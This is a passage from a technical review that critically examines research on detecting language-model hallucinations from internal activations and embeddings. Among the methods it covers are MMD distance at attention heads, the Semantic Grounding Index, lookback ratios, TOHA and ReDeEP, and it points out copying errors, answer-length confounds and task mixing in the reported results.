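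The main table's AUROCs for XSum, a second summarization data set, are actually the SQuAD results (0.93 for Mistral 7B, 0.78 for Llama 2 7B and 0.94 for Llama 2 13B). The whole XSum column, including the margins of error and the scores of nine competing methods, repeats the SQuAD column from another table. This looks like a copying error, especially since Bazarova and colleagues give different XSum figures for the competing methods. Elsewhere in the 2026 version, the comparison of raw distances and p-values gives much lower AUROCs on XSum, from 0.55 to 0.61. These are probably the real figures, which would mean the results are weak on both summarization data sets.

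Oblovatny and colleagues also write that they compared their method with two supervised probes, but neither probe appears in the results. That comparison would have been useful because choosing heads requires labelled answers, and a probe trained on the same labels would show how much of the available information the distance captures. Maximum entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty about its next token and needs no labels, came close to the distance-based method. On RAGTruth question answering, it scored 0.68, 0.65 and 0.62 for Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, while the distance-based scores were 0.69, 0.64 and 0.65.

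### Choosing heads without hallucination labels

In one experiment in the 2026 version, the researchers chose the heads using sentence pairs from natural language inference, without hallucination labels, and then tested those heads on hallucination data. For example, "Ada keeps her bees on a roof" implies "Ada keeps insects" and contradicts "Ada keeps her bees in a cellar". The first sentence in each pair stands in for the prompt, the second for the answer, and contradiction for hallucination.

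They tried three collections of sentence pairs: SNLI, MNLI and the first round of ANLI, whose pairs people wrote to fool existing models. The table gives the AUROCs when a larger distance is treated as the sign of hallucination. The column for labelled answers repeats the results from ordinary head selection.

| Test set and model | Labelled answers | SNLI | ANLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth questions, Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
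| RAGTruth questions, Llama 2 7B | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| RAGTruth questions, Llama 2 13B | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| SQuAD, Mistral 7B | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| SQuAD, Llama 2 7B | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| SQuAD, Llama 2 13B | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.43 |

On RAGTruth, heads chosen from sentence pairs did nearly as well as heads chosen from labelled answers. This suggests that some heads respond to new or contrary information in both short sentences and long answers. The result is the paper's best support for the idea that hallucinated answers lie further from the prompt. It does not show that most heads behave this way, because the researchers picked heads where the distance was larger when the second sentence didn't follow from the first. They did not test whether heads with the opposite pattern would transfer equally well.

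The MNLI results on SQuAD are more surprising because all three models scored below 0.5, which means hallucinated answers were slightly closer to the prompt than grounded ones. Each score is within about two standard deviations of guessing on a single test set, but chance is less likely because the models agree. The same MNLI-chosen heads gave 0.63 to 0.68 on RAGTruth questions, where hallucinated answers were further away. The direction can therefore change between data sets even when the model, kernel, score and method of choosing heads stay the same.

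Oblovatny and colleagues suggest that the structure of each sentence-pair collection matters, and they leave the choice of collection to future work. In practice, this weakens their claim that the method can work without hallucination labels, because someone with a new data set would need labelled answers to find out whether MNLI heads rank them backwards.

The team also computed the distance score for whole layers on sentence pairs and compared it with the predictions of RoBERTa, a smaller language model trained for natural language inference. They describe the correlation as strong and stable for Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B. Because this check did not involve choosing heads, it is useful evidence that distance can track new information. But the models only read these sentences, and a sentence that a person wrote to contradict another may differ from it more obviously than a hallucinated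 answer differs from its source.

### Answer length could produce both directions

Testing on new answers rules out luck, but a third factor, most obviously answer length, could still affect both distance and hallucination. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) ranked Llama 2 13B's RAGTruth answers by token count, with all three tasks pooled. This gave an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any of the 46 uncertainty measures they tested on that model. The share of answers containing a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest.

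Hallucinated answers in RAGTruth tend to be longer partly because the data set mixes tasks. Niu and colleagues found hallucinations in 983 of Llama 2 13B's 1,033 business descriptions but in only 399 of its 989 answers to questions, and the descriptions tend to be longer. But when they divided each task's answers into three groups by length, longer answers still tended overall to contain more hallucinated passages. Outside RAGTruth, *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that hallucinated answers tend to be longer and to vary more in length, both in its main data sets and in HaluEval. It also reports that simple length statistics often match or beat more sophisticated detectors.

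A longer answer may be further from the prompt at one head, because the model adds material of its own, and closer at another, because it reuses the prompt's vocabulary. If longer answers are also more likely to be hallucinated, hallucinated answers will be further away at the first head and closer at the second. Both differences would hold up on new answers, because the link between length and hallucination holds there too, but neither would show that the model processes unsupported content differently. The 2026 score also tends to rise with length even when the distance is the same, which biases the results towards "further" wherever hallucinated answers are longer.

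Comparing answers of similar length removes most of this effect. Agnimo and colleagues split the answers into fifths by length and found that, within each fifth, the number of tokens predicted hallucination hardly better than chance, with average AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.57. Under the same control, two scores based on token probabilities stayed informative in every fifth for Mistral 7B, at 0.64 to 0.75, but were near or below chance for both Llama 2 models. A measure of distance from the prompt might also stay informative or fall to chance, but Oblovatny and colleagues have not reported this test in either version.

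### What would settle the direction

The most useful result would be the signed AUROC of every head. Researchers would fix one kernel in advance, compute the raw distance between each prompt and its answer at all 1,024 heads of Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B, and report how well a larger distance predicts hallucination at each head, leaving values below 0.5 as they are. A histogram would show whether the heads fall mostly above 0.5, mostly below it, or on both sides.

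The existing data are large enough for this test. With Llama 2 7B's 971 answers to RAGTruth questions, the score of a head that carries no information has a standard deviation of about 0.019, so even the most extreme of 1,024 such heads should score between about 0.44 and 0.56. If the heads the team chose in 2025 and 2026 really point in opposite directions, they should fall well outside that range, at opposite ends of the histogram. If the kernel caused the reversal, repeating the calculation with the other kernel would make them switch sides.

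The same calculation also needs to hold length fixed. This can be done by sorting the whole answers for one task into narrow bands of length and comparing hallucinated and grounded answers only within each band. With five bands, the average AUROC would still be accurate to within a few hundredths. Cutting every answer to the same number of tokens would be a worse method, because Niu and colleagues found that hallucinations in question answering tend to come near the end, so the cut would remove many of them.

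None of this requires new annotation, because the answers and labels already exist, and Oblovatny and colleagues have released their code. If most heads stayed on one side of 0.5 within the bands, "closer" or "further" would be a fair description of that model on that task. If large groups of heads remained on both sides, hallucinated answers would be closer to the prompt in some heads and further away in others, and researchers would have to specify which heads they measured.

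## Does it matter whether closeness is measured to the question or to the source text?

The two MMD papers measure the distance from an answer to its whole prompt, which contains both a question and a source text. An answer can be close to one and far from the other, so the choice matters. Hallucinated answers are closer to the question than grounded answers on some test sets and further from it on others, and two papers by one author report conflicting results for the same test set. Hallucinated answers tend to be further from the source, but the difference is modest for realistic errors and large mainly where researchers deliberately swapped the source or the answer.

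### Near the question, near the source, both or neither

For the question "Where does Ada keep her bees?", the four combinations look like this, judging by shared words and topic:

| Answer | Question | Source text | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada keeps her bees on the roof of a bakery in Lyon. | Near | Near | Yes |
| Ada keeps her bees in an orchard. | Near | Far | No |
| In June she took 14 kilograms of honey from two hives. | Far | Near | Yes |
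| City councils often restrict beekeeping. | Far | Far | No |

Closeness to the source does not guarantee support, as the earlier answer about bees in the bakery on Saturdays showed.

A ten-token question makes up about 2% of a typical prompt in RAGTruth question answering, so the MMD between the answer and the prompt mostly reflects the source text and the instructions. The orchard answer could therefore count as far from the prompt even though it repeats most of the question.

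The question and the source text are also hard to separate inside a model. If the source text comes first, attention carries information from it into the question's hidden states. Researchers can avoid this by encoding the two separately, but then they are no longer measuring the hidden states the model used to write the answer.

### The Semantic Grounding Index

Marín (2025), in *Semantic Grounding Index*, takes this route. A sentence encoder, which is a small model that turns a whole text into one vector, encodes the question, the source text and the answer one at a time. Encoders learn to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions, so the angle θ between two vectors can serve as a distance. The index (SGI) is a ratio of two angles:

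SGI = θ(answer, question) / θ(answer, source)

A value above 1 means the answer is closer to the source than to the question. The calculation uses none of the answering model's activations, so SGI results describe finished texts and provide only indirect evidence of what happens inside a model.

Marín hypothesizes that a grounded answer moves away from the question towards the source, while a hallucinated one stays near the question. Marín calls this "semantic laziness" and cites the June 2025 MMD finding that hallucinated answers deviate less from their prompts as consistent with it. However, closeness to a prompt is mostly closeness to the source, so the two claims are less alike than they sound.

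*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) reports SGI for HaluEval's question-answering items with five encoders. Grounded answers average 1.180 and hallucinated ones 0.910. Treating a low SGI as the sign of hallucination gives an average AUROC of 0.805. The paper's May 2026 revision also reports an AUROC of 0.941 for plain cosine similarity between answer and question, which doesn't use the source text.

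The five-encoder average seems to rest on only four separate results, because the row for the encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is identical to the row of averages in Marín's 2025 paper. The overall means barely change. The average's figures match those in the earlier paper, although the stated sample has grown from 5,000 to 10,000 and one set of figures is now attributed to a different encoder.

The angle between question and source limits how far SGI can be from 1, because an answer's angle to the question can differ from its angle to the source by at most that amount. If question and source are 5° apart and the answer is 50° from the source, the answer is between 45° and 55° from the question, and SGI is between 0.9 and 1.1. Marín therefore predicted that SGI would work better when question and source are further apart. In the 2025 results, AUROC rose from 0.721 in the third of items with the smallest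 angles to 0.832 in the third with the largest. This supports the geometric argument but not the laziness hypothesis, since a larger angle would help SGI whether hallucinated answers were near the question or far from it.

### A low index does not put an answer near the question

Suppose a grounded answer is 50° from the question and 42° from the source, while a hallucinated answer is 60° from the question and 66° from the source. Their indices are 50/42 = 1.19 and 60/66 = 0.91, almost exactly the reported averages. The hallucinated answer has the lower index even though it is further from both texts, because its angle to the source is 57% larger than the grounded answer's, while its angle to the question is only 20% larger.

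The May 2026 revision reports that the grounded answer was nearer to the question than the hallucinated one in 88 to 97% of HaluEval pairs. This is consistent with the 0.941 for cosine similarity and contradicts the idea that hallucinated answers stay close to the question.

Marín's 2025 paper had reached the opposite conclusion from the same test set, namely that hallucinated answers differ mainly in being closer to the question. The effect size, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by their standard deviation, was 1.39 to 1.62 for the angle to the question and 0.38 to 0.45 for the angle to the source. However, the table does not give the order of subtraction. If it is grounded minus hallucinated for both angles, as it is for SGI, the hallucinated answers were also closer to the source.

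Answer length could produce that pattern. HaluEval's correct answers are often only a word or two, and *The Illusion of Progress* found that its hallucinated answers tend to be longer. "Ada keeps her bees on the roof of a bakery in Paris" shares more with both the question and the passage than the bare answer "Lyon" does. Length alone does not explain the SGI results, because the index still separated the groups when Marín sorted answers into thirds by length. The paper does not repeat the check for each angle separately.

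Comparing answers to the same question does not remove the length difference between hallucinated and faithful answers. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examines 15,443 pairs of answers to questions about financial filings. The two answers in each pair share a question and a source, but the hallucinated ones average 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0.

### Were the HaluEval answers paired correctly?

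A simpler explanation for the 88 to 97% figure may be that the paired answers belonged to different questions. Li and colleagues had ChatGPT write two false answers to each question and pick the more plausible one. Their instructions give "U.S. Highway 60" as an example of a right answer and "U.S. Highway 70" as the false one. They suggest that the false answers generally look very similar to the true ones and differ only in key details.

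Yet in the May 2026 revision, the cosine similarity between paired answers is only about 0.10 for two of the encoders, which is about what unrelated texts would give. Marín may therefore have compared the grounded answer to one question with the hallucinated answer to another. An answer about Ada's bees will be closer to a question about Ada's bees than an answer about a highway will. This is an inference from one number, but it would explain both the low similarity and the very high AUROC.

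*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) shows how much swapped answers can exaggerate a difference. Sinha scored how badly each answer matched its source by averaging an embedding distance, an entailment model's verdict and a word-by-word comparison. For one dataset, Sinha created hallucinations by swapping answers between questions taken from Google searches. The swapped answers averaged 0.493 and the faithful ones 0.110, and the two sets of scores didn't overlap. In HaluEval, which supplies its own hallucinations, the hallucinated answers averaged 0.332 and the faithful ones 0.302. If both sets of HaluEval scores roughly follow a bell curve, their averages and spreads imply an AUROC of only about 0.56.

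The same score did little better on 300 RAGTruth answers. A threshold that caught 94.5% of the hallucinated answers also flagged 87.7% of the faithful ones, and an uninformative score would flag the same share of each. Another method could detect many of the errors, at least on HaluEval, where GPT-4o-mini as a judge caught 67% of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged 7% of the faithful answers.

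*Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (2025) found a clearer difference in the same direction. Among 5,000 answers based on facts from a knowledge graph, the hallucinated ones aligned less well with the retrieved facts. The effect size was moderate (0.60), and the two groups still overlap heavily.

### Wrong answers in the right frame

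On TruthfulQA, false answers are closer to the question than true ones. This test set has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, along with true and false answers that people wrote. It has no source text, so "hallucinated" means factually false, and researchers can measure only closeness to the question.

In Marín's May 2026 revision, cosine similarity to the question has an AUROC of 0.365 when higher similarity counts as the sign of a true answer, and 0.635 when lower similarity does. False answers therefore tend to be closer to the question here, whereas grounded answers were closer on HaluEval. A natural language inference model also tended to score false answers higher, with an AUROC of 0.311. Marín attributes these results to differences in writing style. The January 2026 version reported a much smaller gap, with true answers at 0.782 radians from the question and false ones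 at 0.763 (about 45° and 44°), and an AUROC of 0.478.

Sentence encoders have trouble with errors that stay on topic because they learn mostly from which words appear together. "Paris is the capital of France" and "Lyon is the capital of France" have the same structure and topic, so their vectors are similar. Marín found it much easier to detect errors that people had written to sound foreign to the topic.

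Marín argues that SGI could detect a wrong detail if it had a source text, because the detail would conflict with the source. This seems doubtful, because changing the location of Ada's bakery from Lyon to Paris would barely change the answer's angle to the passage. Sinha's HaluEval test did supply the source, but the embedding distance could not separate hallucinated answers from faithful ones. In a sample of 30 of the hallucinations, 87% were subtle rewordings or plausible inferences that introduced an error.

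### Distance from the source inside a model

*LatentAudit* (Yu, Xing and Han, 2026) measures closeness using the answering model's own hidden states. It averages the hidden states of the eight most distinctive tokens in an answer at one layer (layer 16 for the Llama models) and compares this average with a vector for the source text. The source vector comes from a separate sentence encoder, so a linear map fitted on 200 calibration examples converts it into the model's own coordinates.

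The measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √((a − s)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − s))

Here *a* is the answer vector, *s* is the converted source vector, and Σ describes how much the vectors usually vary in each direction. A gap counts for more in directions where the vectors vary less. For example, a gap of 2 counts as 4 where the standard deviation is 0.5, but as 0.5 where it is 4.

On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, a larger distance predicted hallucination in Llama 3 8B with an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.648 without the fitted map. Much of the separation appears only after fitting, so, as with a trained kernel, the fitted distance is weak evidence of how far apart the vectors were before fitting.

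The team also tested four kinds of case, starting from 400 faithful examples each from PubMedQA and HotpotQA. HotpotQA questions require combining two Wikipedia passages. In the team's published example, the answer is always "Yes, the therapy reduces mortality", and only the source changes. The AUROC columns show how well the distance separates each kind from the faithful cases, across two Llama and two Qwen models.

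| Case | Source in the illustration | Distance | AUROC, PubMedQA | AUROC, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Therapy significantly reduced mortality | 3.2 | – | – |
| Contradicted | Therapy had no effect on mortality | 7.8 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.99 |
| Wrong document | Patients received a placebo | 8.5 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Partial evidence | Researchers evaluated the therapy in 100 patients | 5.9 | 0.92–0.98 | 0.82–0.86 |

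Partial evidence was clearly the hardest case on HotpotQA, where the researchers removed one of the two passages needed for the answer. On PubMedQA, the wrong document was slightly harder than partial evidence for both Llama models.

The near-perfect results for contradictions are striking, because a source that reports "no effect on mortality" is still on the same topic as the answer. The hidden states may encode the contradiction. But the researchers constructed these cases and calibrated the method on similar ones, so the method may also have learned to recognise some other feature of the altered material. The paper describes the alteration as a replaced source in the main text but as a changed answer in an appendix, which makes it harder to judge what the method detects.

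When the question and answer are kept fixed, as in the illustration, neither answer length nor closeness to the question can explain the larger distance. However, researchers created that distance by moving the source away from the answer, whereas a model that hallucinates without their intervention produces an answer that departs from an unchanged source. Yu and colleagues also did not measure the distance to the question, so we cannot tell from their results whether hallucinated answers stay near it.

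### Drift from the question as context is added

*Shadows in the Attention* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring distance from the question inside a model. The team gave TruthfulQA questions to six Llama, Falcon and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models first received each question alone, then with one more snippet of text added in each of 15 rounds. In one series the snippets were relevant but contained some subtle errors, and in the other they were irrelevant or misleading. After each round, the team took the hidden state of the last token, typically in the final layer, and computed its cosine distance from the state for the question alone.

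The hidden-state figures in the paper's table do not match its conclusion that hallucinations and drift both increase steadily before levelling off. With relevant snippets, the drift of Llama 3 8B rose from 0.193 in round 1 to 0.239 in round 3, then fell to 0.212 by round 15. The drift of Falcon3 7B fell from 0.343 to 0.307. With irrelevant snippets, the drift of Qwen2.5 1.5B fell from 0.139 in round 1 to 0.063 in round 9, while its reported hallucination rate rose from 90% to 100%.

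The team also compared attention patterns using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.693. The divergence settled at about 0.69, which they interpreted as a threshold beyond which hallucinations become fixed. But with the question alone, all the attention falls on a few tokens, while a long prompt spreads it over many more, so the divergence would approach its maximum as the prompt grew, whether the answers were right or wrong.

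The hallucination rates have a problem too. In round 15 with relevant snippets, Llama, Falcon and Qwen models all have the same average similarity to the reference answers, 0.8228. Scores from different models should not match to four decimal places, so the scored text probably included the snippets that all the models received. If so, the hallucination rate rises partly because the amount of added text grows.

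Even if the labels were reliable, a hidden state would drift from its question-only position because the model had read more text. To link this drift to hallucination, researchers would have to compare hallucinated and grounded answers from the same round, with the same amount of added text. Wei, Wang and colleagues instead compare rounds and types of snippet, so readers cannot tell from their drift figures which kind of answer stays closer to the question.

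## What do attention heads and memory layers do when an answer leaves its source?

A transformer's answer can leave its source because the attention heads bring in too little from the source, or because the feed-forward layers add so much from training that it outweighs what the heads brought in. Researchers have found signs of both, mostly in Llama 2 models. The evidence about attention is stronger, although individual heads behave differently from one another. Nearly all the evidence for both is correlational, and the few experiments that altered heads or layers did not isolate a cause of hallucination.

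### Attention to the prompt and to the answer so far

As a model writes, each head divides its attention between the prompt and the part of the answer that already exists. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, turned this division into a number. For one head and the *t*-th answer token, they average the attention weights α over the N prompt tokens and, separately, over the t − 1 earlier answer tokens:

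A(prompt) = (1/N) · Σ α over prompt tokens

A(answer) = (1/(t − 1)) · Σ α over earlier answer tokens

lookback ratio = A(prompt) / (A(prompt) + A(answer))

Because these are averages per token, the ratio depends on position in the answer as well as on the share of attention that goes to the prompt. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to a 400-token prompt and 20% to the 20 answer tokens so far. The averages are 0.002 and 0.01, so the ratio is 0.17. If the head still splits its attention 80 to 20 after 100 answer tokens, the ratio is 0.5. *LEMON* (2026), a paper on monitoring language models, describes the same features and sets the answer average to zero for the first answer token, which makes the ratio there 1 for every head.

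Chuang and colleagues had Llama 2 7B summarize 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions from documents, and GPT-4o marked the hallucinated passages. They averaged each head's ratio over a stretch of text and trained a linear classifier on the 1,024 averages, then trained a second classifier on hidden states for comparison. The table gives AUROCs for new text from the same task and from the other task.

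| Features | Marked passages, same task | Marked passages, other task | Eight-token windows, same task | Eight-token windows, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | 0.89–0.91 | 0.82–0.85 | 0.85–0.87 | 0.66 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | 0.83–0.91 | 0.84–0.85 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.58–0.59 |

The ratios did about as well as hidden states on the marked passages, even though they contain no direct information about what the text says. But in those tests, GPT-4o had already divided the text into hallucinated and faithful passages before the classifier received it. A detector in ordinary use doesn't have those boundaries, and with fixed windows the AUROC on a different task fell to 0.66.

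The classifier's weights suggest that hallucinated text goes with less attention to the prompt at some heads and more at others. At heads with positive weights, a higher ratio counted towards a passage being faithful, and at heads with negative weights, a lower one did. Chuang and colleagues retrained the classifier on question answering with only 100 heads and tested it on summaries. It scored 0.75 with the 100 most positive heads, 0.74 with the 100 most negative, and 0.83 with the 100 that had the largest weights of either sign. They suggest that heads with positive weights tie the answer to the source, while heads with negative weights keep the answer consistent with itself.

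That explanation is plausible, but the weights are weak evidence for it. In a classifier with 1,024 overlapping inputs, a head can receive a negative weight because it corrects for another head, even if its own ratio is higher in faithful text. The correlation between each head's ratio and the labels would be better evidence.

Chuang and colleagues also used the classifier to reduce hallucinations. The model wrote eight candidate continuations of eight tokens each, and the classifier picked the one that looked most faithful. The share of correct summaries on XSum rose from 49.0% to 58.6%. This procedure selects among the model's outputs without changing its attention, so the improvement shows that the ratio helps detect hallucinations, but not that low attention to the prompt causes them.

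### The cost of joining an answer to its prompt

Bazarova and colleagues measure how strongly attention connects an answer to its prompt, rather than how much of it goes there. Their detector, TOHA, works on one head at a time:

1. Treat every token as a point, and let the distance between two tokens be 1 minus the attention weight between them.
2. Set all distances between prompt tokens to zero, so that reaching any prompt token is enough.
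3. Find the cheapest set of links that joins every answer token to the prompt, either directly or through other answer tokens.
4. Add up the lengths of those links and divide by the number of answer tokens.

For example, take the words "bakery", "Lyon" and "Seine" from the false answer about Ada's bees, and let the distance between two words be one minus the attention weight between them. If "bakery" gives a weight of 0.7 to the same word in the passage and "Lyon" gives 0.8, they connect to the prompt at distances of 0.3 and 0.2. "Seine" does not appear in the passage. If it gives a weight of 0.6 to "Lyon" in the answer, it connects through that word at a distance of 0.4, and the average distance is 0.30. If its attention is spread thinly and its largest weight is 0.1, its distance is 0.9 and the average rises to 0.47.

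"Seine" is equally unsupported in both cases. The cost is high when attention is diffuse, but strong attention to the answer's own words can keep it low and would also lower the lookback ratio.

Bazarova and colleagues found two patterns of links typical of hallucinated answers in Mistral 7B. In one, tokens attached to seemingly random places in the prompt, as they would if their attention were spread evenly. In the other, they attached to the marker that opens the prompt, which carries no content. The second pattern fits the method less well because the marker counts as part of the prompt, so a strong link to it adds as little to the method's score as a strong link to "Lyon". Such a link would raise the score only if it were weaker than the links it replaced.

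The team ranked heads by how much higher their average cost was for hallucinated answers than for grounded ones. In each of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, two heads were in the top four on all three data sets compared: RAGTruth questions, RAGTruth news summaries and CoQA. If the top four had been picked at random each time, the expected number of shared heads would have been less than 0.0001. So a few heads seem to respond to hallucination, or to something that regularly accompanies it, across data sets. At some other heads, the average cost was lower for hallucinated answers.

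For the two Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B, TOHA with heads chosen on RAGTruth questions had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.73 on the same task, 0.80 to 0.87 on CoQA, and only 0.57 to 0.64 on news summaries.

### How attention could change the distance

A head's output vector is a weighted mix of vectors from the tokens it attends to, so a change in attention can change the MMD between answer and prompt. The direction isn't obvious. Suppose the head's output vectors for four prompt tokens lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 2, and that the head builds the answer's vectors from the same four points. With minus the distance as the kernel, the squared MMD estimates are:

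| Attention of the four answer tokens | Answer vectors | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Each to a different point | One at each corner | −1.14 |
| Spread evenly over all four | All at the centre | 0.55 |
| All to the same point | All at one corner | 1.14 |

If hallucinated answers have evenly spread attention, they lie further from the prompt than grounded answers that draw on several places, but closer than grounded answers that concentrate on one. The same attention pattern could therefore put hallucinated answers either further from the prompt than grounded ones or closer to it, and Oblovatny and colleagues reported both results. Attention to the answer's own words complicates this, because it mixes in vectors that the prompt doesn't contain. Computing attention patterns and MMD at the same heads would show whether real models behave this way.

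### A score for the source and a score for memory

Attention weights don't show whether information survives after a head reads it, and they don't cover the feed-forward layers. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) tried to address both gaps with two scores in *ReDeEP*.

The first score, for use of the source, starts with the 10% of source tokens that a head attends to most when the model is at answer token *n*. It averages their final-layer hidden states into a vector *e* and compares this with the answer token's own final-layer state x_n:

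E = (e · x_n) / (‖e‖ · ‖x_n‖)

This is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. The score for a whole answer is the average over its tokens.

The second score, for parametric knowledge, measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the model's prediction. A technique called the logit lens converts a hidden state from the middle of the model into probabilities for the next word, as if it were the final state. Sun and colleagues do this just before and just after the feed-forward layer and compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between the two sets of probabilities:

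P = JSD(q(before), q(after))

The score is 0.37 if a layer shifts the probabilities of two candidate words from 90% and 10% to 10% and 90%, and 0 if it changes nothing. The divergence is symmetric, so a layer gets the same score for replacing "Lyon" with a remembered city as for replacing the remembered city with "Lyon". Calling this a parametric knowledge score assumes that whatever these layers add comes from memory.

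Sun and colleagues computed both scores for Llama 2 7B's answers in RAGTruth. Hallucinated answers had lower source scores on average than grounded ones at 1,006 of the 1,024 heads, and higher parametric scores in the later feed-forward layers. Because the source score measures closeness inside the model, and the comparison covered all heads rather than a selected subset, this is better evidence than the MMD results that hallucinated answers lie further from the source, at least in the final layer.

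However, the 1,006 results aren't independent confirmations, because every head's score uses the same final-layer states and heads differ only in which source tokens they select. If the hidden states of hallucinated answers are less similar to source tokens in general, almost any selection of tokens will show the difference. A general difference between business descriptions and answers to questions could have the same effect, and the team doesn't break down the results by task.

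The heads with the largest differences tended to be copying heads, whose learned weights make the model more likely to repeat a word they attend to. The correlation was moderate, at 0.41.

### Does the model miss the source or lose it?

A low source score could mean that heads attend to the wrong part of the source, or that they attend to the right part and later computation discards the information. To test which, Sun and colleagues took hallucinated answers from Llama 2 7B and found the source passage that received the most attention while the model wrote the faulty words. GPT-4o judged that this passage could reveal the answer's conflict with the source in 77.5% of cases. The team concluded that the model usually attends to the right place and loses the information afterwards.

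This fits Chuang and colleagues' results, since a head can attend to the right sentence and still give the prompt less weight overall. However, the test has no baseline. GPT-4o might also have answered yes for many passages that the model did not attend to, especially since GPT-4o's instructions included the reason for the conflict. It is also unclear which passage would be the right one for an unsupported addition such as the Saône.

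Sun and colleagues then altered the model and measured how much the probability of a set of truthful answers fell. In one experiment, they replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise, and did the same to 32 other heads in the same layers for comparison. In another, they multiplied the output of five feed-forward layers by ten and compared the effect with that of altering neighbouring layers. The probability fell more when they altered the copying heads or the chosen feed-forward layers than when they altered the others.

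The experiment supports the conclusion that these heads and layers affect the probability of truthful answers, which is narrower than the causal relationship with hallucination that the paper describes. Multiplying a layer's output by ten could make almost any sensible text less probable, and the researchers did not generate new answers with the altered models and count the hallucinations.

Sun and colleagues' method for reducing hallucinations comes closer to a causal test. When the combined score for a token exceeds a threshold, the method strengthens the copying heads and weakens the feed-forward layers. On RAGTruth with the Llama 2 models, it multiplied the heads' outputs by 5 and the layers' outputs by 0.2. They report that this reduced hallucinations to some extent, as judged by GPT-4o. Because the method changes the heads and layers together, the result can't show which of them mattered.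 Making a model copy more may also improve faithfulness even if weak copying didn't cause the original errors.

### Strong results on mixed tasks, weak ones on a single task

As a detector, ReDeEP adds up the parametric scores of some feed-forward layers and subtracts the weighted source scores of some copying heads. These are its AUROCs on RAGTruth in the version that scores each token:

| Model | Source score only | Parametric score only | Both |
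|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

Adding the parametric score to the source score improves the result by only 0.01 to 0.02. In a second version, which compares chunks of text using a separate embedding model, combining the two scores improves the result by 0.04 to 0.10.

Oblovatny and colleagues tested ReDeEP again in their 2026 paper and got much lower AUROCs on most data sets:

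| Model | RAGTruth questions | News summaries | SQuAD | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.73 |

The mix of tasks could explain much of the gap on RAGTruth. Sun and colleagues report one figure for all three tasks, whereas Oblovatny and colleagues tested question answering and summarization separately. Llama 2 13B hallucinated far more often in business descriptions than in answers to questions. Based on Niu and colleagues' counts, scoring every description 1 and every answer to a question 0 would give an AUROC of 0.82 on those two tasks combined, without using any activations. That is as high as ReDeEP's result for this model. Three other detectors in Sun and colleagues' comparison, all classifiers trained on the model's internal activations, also scored 0.80 to 0.81 on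 Llama 2 13B, as we would expect if the mix of tasks makes hallucinated answers easy to recognize.

Tuning may account for some of the rest. Sun and colleagues chose the number of heads and layers, and the balance between the two scores, separately for each model and data set. On RAGTruth, the token version uses 3 heads and 30 of the 32 feed-forward layers for Llama 3 8B, but 1 head and 10 layers for Llama 2 7B. Using 30 layers is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few late layers add too much from memory. Oblovatny and colleagues do not say in their main text which version they ran or how they set these numbers, so a poor choice could have lowered the scores they reported.

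Neither explanation covers CoQA well, since ReDeEP reached 0.72 and 0.73 there with the Llama 2 models on a single task. The original AUROCs no longer offer much support for the proposed mechanism, though the low scores elsewhere don't refute it, because a badly weighted sum of two informative scores can still rank answers poorly. Running the original settings on each RAGTruth task separately would show how much of the result depends on mixing the tasks.

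### When average activations look the same

*What are Models Thinking about?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared several internal features of Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B on HaluEval and on news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail. The average activations of hallucinated and factual outputs overlapped on both data sets. The lookback ratio also overlapped on HaluEval but was lower for hallucinated outputs on the news summaries.

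HaluEval may have shown no difference because the main comparison probably included no source text. The team used HaluEval to study factual errors and added retrieved text only in a separate experiment. Their ratio also differs from the original. As written, their formula gives the share of a token's attention that goes to all earlier tokens, including those in the answer. A lower value would then mean that the token attends more to itself, but not necessarily less to the source.

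Their other attention measure was entropy, which is high when attention is spread over many tokens. Entropy was higher for hallucinated outputs on both data sets, consistent with the diffuse attention Bazarova and colleagues found. But it also rose in correct answers when the team added retrieved text, so entropy should be compared only between prompts and answers of similar length.

The hidden states contained information that helped distinguish hallucinated from factual outputs, even though their averages overlapped. A classifier trained on Llama 2 7B's hidden states correctly identified 76% of the hallucinated outputs and 76% of the factual ones on HaluEval, and 75% and 74% on the news data. An average over thousands of numbers can stay the same while some rise and others fall, and a classifier can use those individual changes.

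However, a hidden-state classifier trained on one data set had an accuracy of only 0.52 or 0.53 on the other. The lookback ratio did slightly better, at 0.54 and 0.57. The table lists identical transfer results for Vicuna and Llama 2, probably because of a copying error, so it provides evidence about only one model. Chuang and colleagues had found much better transfer between news summaries and document questions, where both tasks supplied a source and GPT-4o had marked the passages.

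### Correct, false and irrelevant passages

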